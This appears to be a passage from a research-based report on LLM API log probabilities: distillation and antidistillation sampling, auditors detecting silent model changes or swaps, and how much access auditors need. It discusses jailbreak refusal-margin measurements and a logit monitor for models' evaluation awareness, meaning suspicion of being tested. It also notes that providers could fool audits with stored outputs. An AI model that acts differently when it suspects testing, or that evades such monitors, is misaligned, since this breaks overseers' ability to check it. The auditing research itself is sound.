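A reduction of this size could still matter, but it might leave a copier with a useful amount of data. A campaign of 16 million exchanges that lost 90% to 99% of them would keep between 160,000 and 1.6 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Fort's argument about efficiency carries more weight when a provider limits how much text a copier can collect. A copier who can no longer buy more text has a stronger reason to want logprobs, since they would teach the student more per answer.

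### The providers' case for withholding

The main safety argument is that a copy may acquire a model's skills without its safeguards. A provider can train its model to refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and can monitor how customers use it. If a competitor copies the model's abilities and releases them in an open-weight model, the original provider can't make the new model refuse such requests or monitor its use. In its October report, Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models.

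The safety argument for hiding model outputs is stronger for reasoning than for logprobs, because the companies' experiments show that full reasoning transfers cybersecurity skills. For logprobs, providers can point out that they make distillation more efficient and reveal details of the model's architecture. Providers also have a commercial interest in making their models expensive to copy, which doesn't refute the safety argument but is a reason to ask for evidence.

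Restrictions also burden legitimate customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. According to 许, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but the company charges for blocked requests, and some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who would have paid for trillions of tokens. OpenAI's November report gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞.

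Withholding logprobs also rules out methods such as Plugin and makes outside checks harder. A provider could reduce these problems by giving logprobs to vetted customers, or only for models that are no longer worth copying. OpenAI already does something similar, since its older models still return 20 logprobs.

### Text that teaches less: antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning could try to make the text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that, at each step, favours tokens that would make a student model worse if it learned from them.

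The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in:

1. It measures the stand-in's loss on a task that it wants to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates which small change to the parameters would increase this loss fastest.
2. It applies that change to a copy of the stand-in, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task.
3. While the teacher writes, both small models compute log probabilities for the next token.
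4. The method raises the teacher's logits for tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the original stand-in does.

With the teacher's temperature at 1, the rule is

```
z_new = z_teacher + α(log p_worse − log p_stand-in)
```

This is the DExperts formula, with the worse copy as the expert and the original stand-in as the anti-expert. It works because training on a token moves the student's parameters in the direction that makes that token more likely. If the same direction also makes the student worse at mathematics, the worse copy will already give the token a higher probability than the original stand-in does.

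Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 50% each, and the stand-in gives each of them 30%. The worse copy gives the first 33% and the second 27%. With α = 10, the first token's weight is multiplied by (33/30)^10, or 2.59, and the second's by (27/30)^10, or 0.35. The first token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. A reader might find either token reasonable, but over a long text these choices add up to poor training data.

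Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 as the teacher, a small Qwen model as the stand-in and a small Llama model as the student. On mathematics problems, the student learned considerably less from the altered text than from ordinary samples, even when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. The effect therefore held even though the student and the stand-in came from different model families.

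A larger α gives more protection but also makes the teacher's answers worse. Paying customers who have no intention of copying anything receive the altered text too, so a provider would have to decide how much accuracy it is willing to give up in their answers. It also has to run two small models alongside the large one at every step.

The method mainly protects the reasoning. Final answers must stay correct to be useful to customers, so a copier can still use them to check a student model's work during reinforcement learning. Grades and practice tasks would also keep most of their value. OpenAI's results with summaries suggest that such training can make up for a good deal of missing or poor reasoning.

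Antidistillation sampling also gives a provider a reason to withhold logprobs. If the API returned the teacher's original probabilities with the altered text, as vLLM does by default when it applies a bias, a copier could train on those probabilities and avoid much of the distortion.

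## Using log probabilities to check a model from outside

Withholding log probabilities makes a model harder to copy, but it also makes changes to the model harder for customers to notice. Companies build software around a particular model, researchers need to repeat their experiments on it, and regulators who have assessed it assume the provider will keep serving the same one. But a provider may retrain the model, store its weights less precisely to save money, or edit its hidden instructions. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

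### Watching a single token

In "Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs", Chauvin and colleagues proposed a very cheap way to detect such changes:

1. The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its top logprobs.
2. The auditor repeats the request, for example ten times, and averages the logprob of each token.
3. Later, the auditor collects a second batch in the same way.
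4. For each token, the auditor takes the absolute difference between the two averages, then averages these differences over all tokens.
5. A permutation test estimates how often noise alone would produce a result this large.

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its real value can't be higher. The prompt doesn't need to relate to the change, because most kinds of retraining alter nearly all of a model's weights and so shift its logits on any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only about 1% better than a single-letter prompt.

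The auditor can't simply check whether the numbers are identical, because logprobs are slightly noisy. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and the number of requests that a server handles together affects that order.

The permutation test measures this noise from the readings themselves. Suppose a token's logprobs are −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02 in the first batch and −1.08, −1.10 and −1.12 in the second, so the averages differ by 0.10. If nothing has changed, each reading was equally likely to fall in either batch. There are 20 ways to divide six readings into two batches of three, and only two of them give a difference of 0.10: the actual division and the same one with the batches swapped. Chance would produce a difference this large one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence of a change. With ten readings in each batch and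 again no overlap between the batches, the probability would be about 1 in 92,000.

### Tests on altered models

To measure how small a change the method could detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on between 1 and 512 extra conversations, removed a share of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares the wording of longer answers to 25 prompts.

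The main measure was AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a method gives a higher score when comparing a model with an altered version than when comparing the model with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | AUC over 290 altered models | Tokens per comparison (input, output) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 28, 20 | $0.14 |
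| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000, 9,900 | $332 |
| Wording of answers | 0.670 | 29,000, 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and cover one round of requests an hour. A full comparison uses ten rounds from each period, so an auditor on this budget would need several hours to confirm a change.

Logprob tracking's overall lead over the algebra questions was small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Its advantage was clearer for small changes. It had an AUC of at least 0.9 when the researchers removed only 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions reached that level only when about 6% of the weights were removed, and the comparison of wording only when half were. Logprob tracking could even detect a single step of ordinary training on one conversation. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, the form of training that uses fewer computing resources,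 probably because it changes the weights much less. In one small model, a LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

### 37 suspected changes in commercial services

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They couldn't know when a provider had changed something, so they used a strict rule. They compared each set of 24 readings with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A difference of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

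| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there were probably 35 separate events.

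The readings are strong evidence that the outputs shifted, but they don't show why, or whether the answers got worse. On one Chutes endpoint, the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of this shows that a provider secretly swapped in a cheaper model.

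A model's behavior can also shift by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went unnoticed for weeks.

Finding no change is weaker evidence than finding one. The strict rule could have missed smaller changes at OpenAI, and a setting that only makes answers end sooner might not affect the first token. A dishonest provider could also recognise the letter "x" and return stored logprobs, although an auditor who varied the prompts might catch this. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

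### Detecting changes and swaps from text alone

Logprob tracking works only on endpoints that return logprobs. In 2025, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter did so. The same team therefore developed B3IT, which needs only the first word of each answer.

B3IT looks for prompts where two tokens are tied for the highest logit. At a temperature of zero, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, so when two are tied, small fluctuations in the logits determine which one appears, and repeated requests give different answers. If the model changes slightly, one token usually gets a higher logit than the other and appears every time. The test is very sensitive at low temperatures. Raising one of two tied logits by 0.01 changes the odds to only 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but to about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.001.

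To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. In tests on altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT costs about 16 times as much as logprob tracking, though the two studies used different sets of altered models. Both methods are cheap enough for one person to monitor hundreds of endpoints.

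The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B. The match confirms that the method can detect a real swap. It also shows that when a change surprises a customer, the provider may have announced it.

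All these methods compare a model's outputs with its earlier ones, so they can't detect a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. An auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to detect that. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama endpoints tested deviated from the published weights. The paper's own method needs only single-token answers and identifies models by patterns such as which numbers they produce most often when asked for a random one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service's answers with those of an authentic model on the auditor's own machine. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) also compares answers with a trusted reference and uses logprobs only as an extra check.

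Swaps between quite different models are easy to detect. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), one method needs eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. But the paper also cites a study that concluded software tests alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions, such as a slightly compressed version of the same model.

### What a list of 20 tokens leaves out

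A list of the top 20 logprobs is enough to detect that a model has changed, but some safety checks need the probabilities of particular words. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, wanted to see how jailbreaks succeed, and not only how often. They compiled lists of words typical of compliance and of refusal. At each step of an answer they computed

```
margin = average logit of compliance words − average logit of refusal words
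```

using the ten highest-scoring tokens from each list. A negative margin means that refusal is ahead.

The researchers tried three kinds of jailbreak on four open models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination of jailbreak and model. One type of attack succeeded about equally often on Llama and Qwen, at 55% and 58%, but the margins developed differently. Across all tests, refusal usually took the lead early when an attack failed, and late or never when it succeeded. The timing of this crossing distinguished successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.78. A rule that stopped suspicious answers after five tokens reduced the success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It stopped no ordinary harmless questions, but it stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks.

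Park and colleagues then repeated the calculation for Llama 3.1 8B with only the top 20 tokens at each step. On average, the list contained 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens. The resulting margin was almost uncorrelated with the real one and had the right sign only 52% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. Even a list of 200 tokens contained at most 11% of the refusal tokens.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers with YES or NO. They scored each answer by dividing the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. Using only the top 20 tokens changed the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by less than 0.0001. In the worst case, both words were missing from the top 20 for 7 of 4,883 answers.

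The difference comes from what the model is writing when it is measured. After a request for YES or NO, those two words are nearly always at the top of the list. In the middle of an ordinary answer, for example after "The first step is to", hardly any refusal words are likely to come next. The refusal measure also needs ten tokens of each kind, so a list of 20 would suffice only if it contained nothing else. An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a question with two possible answers, but not when observing a model during its normal work.

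A provider could solve this by returning the logprobs of tokens that the auditor names, which would take much less data than returning full logits. The same access would allow a check described in *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, the check calculates the probability that the model would continue with "The user might be testing". This probability was higher on safety tests than in ordinary conversations. On prompts where the model voiced such a suspicion in only some of its answers, the probability was about as high in the other answers. The measure may therefore reveal a suspicion that a reader of the text would miss, but it seems to depend more on the prompt than on the particular answer.

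### Log probabilities as a measure of confidence

Customers often use logprobs to decide which answers to trust. Gulati and Wunder's experiment shows how much information is lost by using only the model's written verdict. With Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the model's written YES or NO distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.58, while the probability of YES had an AUC of 0.87. Across the three models and two problem sets, AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for the verdicts and from 0.70 to 0.87 for the probabilities.

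A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. One reason, discussed in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026), is that an answer's probability can be split among several ways of writing it. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "PARIS" 0.1 and "The", as the start of "The capital is Paris", 0.4. The model is certain of the answer, but the top token's probability suggests only 50% confidence. Katz avoids much of this problem by asking the model for a rating from 1 to 5 and reading the probability of each number. The entropy of the five probabilities then measures uncertainty, and it tended to be higher for ambiguous items.

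Scores can also bunch at the extremes. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, 68% to 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of zero or one. Such scores can still help someone decide which answers to review first, but a score of 0.99 doesn't necessarily mean a 99% chance of being right.

The model's internal activations contain more information than its output probabilities. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the activations, then used it and the probability of YES separately to select the most doubtful 5% of answers for review. With Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the classifier caught 49% of the errors, compared with 26% for the probability of YES. In the other five tests, the classifier's advantage was between 1 and 11 percentage points. However, when they trained the classifier on one set of problems and used it on the other, it did worse than the probability of YES in five of six cases.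 Logprobs are therefore the safer choice on a new kind of task, for which nobody has labelled examples.

Without logprobs, auditors usually have to ask the model how confident it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) asks recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 1 to 100. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) argues that such ratings reveal little about the errors a model makes confidently. It instead uses a second model, whose logprobs are visible, to judge whether the first model's action is correct.

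### Checking calibration with one request per question

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. Auditors normally need the probabilities to check this. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can use logit bias instead for questions with two possible answers.

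Suppose the model must answer A for yes or B for no, with greedy decoding. To learn whether its probability of A is at least t, the auditor adds this bias to A's logit:

```
bias = −log(t / (1 − t))
```

For t = 0.8, the bias is −1.39, which divides A's odds by four. If the model still answers A, then A's original odds were at least 4 to 1, so A's original probability was at least 0.8.

Carlini's team used repeated requests of this kind to work out hidden logits. Plaud and colleagues send only one request per question and never learn the individual probabilities. To estimate the calibration error, they ask some questions with a threshold of 0.8 and others with 0.9. Subtracting the share of answers above 0.9 from the share above 0.8 gives the share in between. They do the same for questions whose correct answer is yes. If 10% of all questions fall in this range, and 6% fall in it and have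 yes as the correct answer, then yes is correct about 60% of the time when the model gives it a probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

A random threshold t also gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth. If the correct answer is yes, the auditor records a penalty of 2(1 − t) when the probability is below t, and zero otherwise. If the hidden probability is 0.7, for example, the true Brier score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The threshold is above 0.7 in 30% of cases, and the penalty in those cases averages 0.3, so the overall average is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

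The auditor needs more questions with this method than with visible probabilities. According to the paper's upper bounds for the calibration error, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 316 times as many questions with this method, compared with about 32 times as many when the probabilities are visible.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the models' probabilities from it. With one request per question, its estimates of the calibration error were much closer to the reference than estimates based on the models' stated confidence. It took four or five requests per question to do as well by working out the hidden logits. They also used the method to find the temperature that best corrects a model's overconfidence, and got over 98% of the improvement possible with visible probabilities.

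The method covers only questions with two answers, and it doesn't work with OpenAI's reasoning models, since they reject logit bias.

### More access for vetted auditors

Providers could give approved auditors more information than customers get. Each level of access would permit different checks.

| Access | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Detecting many changes and swaps, testing answers |
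| Top 20 logprobs | Cheaper detection of small changes, confidence on questions with a few possible answers |
| Logprobs of any token, or full logits | Refusal diagnostics, and amplified differences if the auditor also gets an earlier version |
| Internal activations | Better error detection on familiar tasks, and searches for hidden biases |

Some faults are hard to find from outside, which is the case for deeper access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed how models represented gender internally while they assessed credit applications. Most of the models showed substantial bias, although the usual test, which swaps explicit gender words in the prompt, often suggested little or none. Once deeper access had shown the researchers where to look, they were able to confirm the bias from outside with a test that used men's and women's names.

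One objection to sharing full logits is that they leak details of a model and make it easier to copy. Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers now show only the chosen token's value and no longer accept logit bias, perhaps because of the earlier attacks. A provider could reduce the risk by running an auditor's code on its own servers and releasing only the results, or by limiting the number of requests. A refusal diagnostic needs the logprobs of about 100 chosen tokens, far fewer than the thousands needed to find a model's width.

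Providers can also argue that auditors don't need special access because text-only methods keep improving. B3IT comes close to logprob tracking, and *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), which checks whether a model has seen test questions during training, reports that its text-only score rivals several methods with full access. The argument works for those tasks but not for refusal diagnostics, where the relevant words never appear in the text.

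A more serious problem is that auditors may examine a different model from the one customers use. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* points out that ordinary changes to a service can cause this without any deception. An auditor could publish reference readings from the tested version for customers to compare with their own. Customers would then need access to some logprobs too, or a text-only method such as B3IT. A logit signature would identify the model more precisely but requires far more than 20 logprobs.

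Vetting also means that someone has to choose the auditors. Providers can exclude their critics, and small research groups may not qualify under a government's rules. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints without anyone's approval because the providers offered logprobs to every customer. If only approved auditors could get logprobs, this kind of independent monitoring would have to rely on text.
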